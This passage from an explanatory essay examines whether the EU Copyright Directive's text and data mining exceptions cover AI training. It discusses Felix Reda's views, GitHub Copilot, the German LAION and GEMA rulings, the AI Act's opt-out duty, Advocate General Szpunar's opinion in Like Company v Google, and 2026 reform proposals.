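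Parliament did adopt one passage from his 2017 amendments, the account of normalisation that he shared with Comodini Cachia, as recital 8a of the September text.

The scientific publishers' association STM welcomed Parliament's position, according to a round-up of reactions by the International Publishers Association, but it was responding to the whole report. Reda's page on Article 3 assesses only the Commission's proposal. Article 4 removes the exclusion he criticised in that proposal but lets each rightholder restore it for its own works.

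The library federation IFLA called the September version "only a little better" than the Commission's proposal, because a simple "all rights reserved" notice could block mining and because the rules would differ between countries. The trilogue addressed the differences between countries by making the exception mandatory. It partly addressed the problem with notices, since an ordinary copyright notice on a web page no longer counts as an opt-out unless it is machine-readable. IFLA was pleased that users could keep their datasets under both exceptions, but Parliament had written a storage rule only for the research exception.

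COMMUNIA judged the final text "innovation- and user-hostile". It expected many people to give up on mining because they would first have to work out which rules applied to them and whether they needed a licence. COMMUNIA had been less critical of Voss's draft, which also relied on an opt-out. In June 2018 it had thought his compromise might be the closest anyone could get to an exception for everyone, given the politics of the time.

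## Whether the general exception covers AI training

To train a language model, a company copies a very large amount of text. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts words well. The company needs a licence or an exception for the copies it makes in the EU. According to *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, a briefing by the law firm REVERA, AI developers rely on Article 4. Training fits the directive's broad definition of mining fairly easily, because the program finds which words tend to follow which others and records the result in the parameters.

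Others doubt that the definition is that broad. A commentary from IP STARS, a guide to intellectual property lawyers, points out that the EU Court of Justice interprets copyright exceptions strictly, and questions whether generative AI, which produces new text, images or music, counts as analysis. Opponents also say that lawmakers in 2019 did not have such systems in mind.

### What lawmakers knew about AI

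On felixreda.eu, Reda listed "training artificial intelligence systems" as a use of mining, alongside the analysis of large data sets. The page is undated, but he wrote it after Voss replaced Comodini Cachia in June 2017, and probably before the Legal Affairs Committee voted in June 2018, because he describes the other committees' proposals as still open.

Others also linked text and data mining to AI. On 9 April 2018 the European Alliance for Research Excellence, a coalition that campaigned for a broad exception, joined other groups in an open letter asking the Commission for mining rules that would help Europe benefit from AI. Specialists already knew of the link. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) recalls writing about AI and mining since 2012.

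The directive never mentions AI. But recital 18 gives "the development of new applications or technologies" as one purpose of text and data mining, and under recital 3, copyright legislation should be "future-proof".

Lawmakers therefore had good reason to know that people would use the exception to train some AI systems. It is much harder to show that they foresaw generative AI. Reda's page treats AI as a research method and does not discuss systems that write or draw. Such systems already existed. In October 2018, during the trilogue, Christie's sold a portrait made with an algorithm for $432,500. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, on 14 February 2019, the day after the negotiators reached their agreement, and released ChatGPT almost four years later.

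Voss told the Guardian in February 2025 that the 2019 directive was not conceived for generative AI. His statement is some evidence of the directive's intended scope because he was its rapporteur, although by then he was also calling for better protection of creative work.

Even if he is right, Article 4 may still cover training. Laws often apply to later inventions, and a definition that begins with "any" technique makes that more likely here. Rightholders have a stronger argument about harm. Recital 17's assumption that mining does them very little harm is plausible for a table of word counts, but a model that produces news summaries or illustrations may compete with the people whose works it was trained on. The opt-out gives them some protection, but a photographer who had never heard of AI training in 2021 had little reason to use it before somebody copied her pictures.

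### Reda's defence of GitHub Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a test version of Copilot, which suggests code as they type. GitHub had trained it on public code, much of it under copyleft licences, which let anyone change and redistribute a program as long as the new version carries the same licence. Some free-software developers accused GitHub of infringing their copyright, since it planned to charge for Copilot.

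Reda (2021) disagreed in an article for the German site heise.de, which he also published in English in July. At the time, he worked for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, and Linux Magazine's *The Latest Challenge to Copyleft* describes him as a member of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He did not yet work for GitHub, where he later became director of developer policy.

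His reasoning was the same as in 2015, but he could now also cite the 2019 directive. Under it, he wrote, scraping code or any other work is legal "regardless of the licence used". Rightholders who object must opt out in machine-readable form, for instance through robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from all or part of a site. He took it for granted that training a commercial AI system counts as mining.

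The general exception was the right one for Copilot because Article 4 applies to computer programs and Article 3 does not. This supports Reda's argument, though he did not mention it. His phrase "regardless of the licence" is slightly too broad. A standard copyleft licence does not reserve mining, but if a developer added an express, machine-readable reservation, it could count as an opt-out.

Reda also warned free-software developers that wider copyright would strengthen the much more common licences that forbid sharing. One reader replied that copyleft needs strong copyright, because copyright lets developers force companies to disclose their source code. This is a fair objection to Reda's political advice, but it does not affect his reading of Article 4.

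### When a model repeats its training data

Most of the critical comments under the article were about Copilot's output. Several readers pointed out that Copilot had reproduced, word for word, a famous function from the game Quake III Arena that calculates an inverse square root by an unusual method. *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories to Train a Machine Learning Model*, a paper on the Free Software Foundation's website, also notes that Copilot sometimes produces code found verbatim in its training set.

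TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright* reported in June 2021 that, according to GitHub's own research, Copilot copied code in about 0.1% of cases. If that means one suggestion in a thousand, a million suggestions would contain about a thousand copies, though a single programmer may rarely notice one.

Reda answered that short snippets are rarely original enough for protection, and gave "i = i+1" as an example. This applies to trivial lines but not to the Quake function, which readers considered highly original. He also argued that copyright protects only human creations, so a machine's output is not a work and cannot be a derivative work of the training data. That conclusion does not follow, because a photocopy is not a new work either, yet someone who sells photocopies of a novel infringes the author's rights.

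Article 4 only permits copies made for mining. It covers a linguist whose program copies articles to count their words. If the program then showed a whole article to a stranger, it would make another copy for a different purpose. Putting that copy online would also involve the right to make works available to the public, for which Article 4 contains no exception. A company can therefore train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright through the model's output.

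It is harder to say whether the exception covers the model's parameters. One reader compared them to a compressed video, which loses some detail but is still a copy. If users can get a protected text back out of a model, the developer may have kept a copy of it long after the analysis ended.

### German courts on photographs and song lyrics

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had built a dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. Developers used the dataset to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description, even though the agency's terms forbade automated downloading.

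The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 under the German version of Article 3, since LAION was doing non-commercial research. It did not have to rule on Article 4, but it suggested that an opt-out in ordinary English might be machine-readable, because software can now interpret such sentences.

On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal. It held that the general exception protected LAION as well, because the agency's terms were not machine-readable with 2021 technology. The ruling supports AI developers on collecting training material, but the court did not have to judge a finished model because LAION had only assembled a dataset.

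On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that their parameters therefore contained copies. In its view, the general exception can cover copying to prepare and analyse training data, but not copies that remain in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

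The two results are compatible, because a developer may be free to copy a song for analysis and still be liable if the model retains it. But that liability makes Article 4 less useful to developers, because they cannot easily predict which texts a model will memorise.

The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale web scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. This supports a broad reading of the definition of mining, although indexing a page for a search engine differs considerably from training a chatbot.

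### The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 connects Article 4 with AI training more directly than the Copyright Directive does. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive.

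This duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training, so it supports the developers' reading. But the AI Act did not amend the directive, and what lawmakers assumed in 2024 is only indirect evidence of what their predecessors meant in 2019.

The duty also benefits rightholders. Copyright is territorial, and a company that trains its model in California might make none of the relevant copies in the EU. Under the AI Act, it must still respect EU copyright rules if it offers the model in Europe. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, disagrees with those who regard this as an attempt to apply EU law abroad.

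### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case before the EU Court of Justice arose from a Hungarian news article that Google's chatbot Gemini summarised (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The article, published in July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide that the article did not mention. The news site's owner, Like Company, claims that Google infringed the press publishers' right created by Article 15 of the 2019 directive. It does not claim copyright in the articles.

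The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training a model reproduces press publications and whether Article 4 permits it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release in Spanish, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google used these articles for training. He also concludes that training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use that Article 15 covers.

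Szpunar answered the questions anyway, concluding that, as a rule, Article 4 permits the free use of protected works to train a language model. He based this on the text, context and purpose of the exception, and found that the three-step test does not require a different interpretation. But he cautioned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

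Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains the limits that Szpunar set. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protection measures, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt or Google-Extended, Google's control for website owners. A website's terms may also be enough if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can reliably interpret them. Recital 18 treats terms as machine-readable without setting such a test. Szpunar's test favors developers more, but what satisfies it will change as crawlers improve.

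He treats Gemini's answers separately. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can fetch current articles and use them to write its reply. The facts in those articles remain free to use, but Google may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini gets past a paywall or another effective barrier, or if the answer recognisably reuses an article's expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Google is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it fails to take credible and effective measures against such use. According to Rijo, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet Szpunar's test.

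The Court of Justice of the European Union is not bound by the opinion, and its judges have only begun to deliberate. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not address Article 4. The European Copyright Society, which Reda had quoted in support of a broad exception, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the case were so unclear.

There is also a dispute about whether publishers can use their right to refuse in practice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel notes that no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site that depends on Google for its readers may be reluctant to refuse Google anything, even if opting out takes one line in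 a file.

### Proposals for reform

Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, with Voss as rapporteur, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Members wanted developers to disclose the works they use and rightholders to receive fair payment. The resolution supports rightholders politically, but like the one that followed Reda's report in 2015, it left the law unchanged, including Articles 3 and 4.

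The directive provides for a review by the Commission no sooner than 7 June 2026. On 29 September the Commission opened a consultation on possible changes to copyright (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) quotes the Commission as considering "targeted" amendments. The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has separate parts on generative AI and on research, so it touches on the subject matter of both exceptions. Replies were due by 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion.

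Much of the disagreement is now about how the opt-out works. REVERA notes that most online content has no reservation in the required format, and that few websites have adopted TDMRep, a technical specification for making one. If Article 4 covers training, developers can therefore train on most of the web by default.

Biga (2026) defends the opt-out in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, arguing that it lets AI companies work without licensing every item while creators keep some control. He concedes that easier access to data reduces the direct benefits to its owners, and he wants standard machine-readable reservations. He also argues that copyright can still protect creators when a model produces output. This will help a songwriter whose lyrics ChatGPT repeats, but not an illustrator who loses work to a model that imitates her style without copying a particular picture.

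Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, says in its consultation submission *Key Issues* (2026) that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes an agreed standard and an EU register of opt-outs. For research, it calls for a broad exception that allows commercial partnerships and that neither contracts nor technical locks can override. Researchers would also gain the right to share their mining datasets so that others could reproduce the results. Reda's 2017 amendments on technical locks would have helped everyone, not only researchers.
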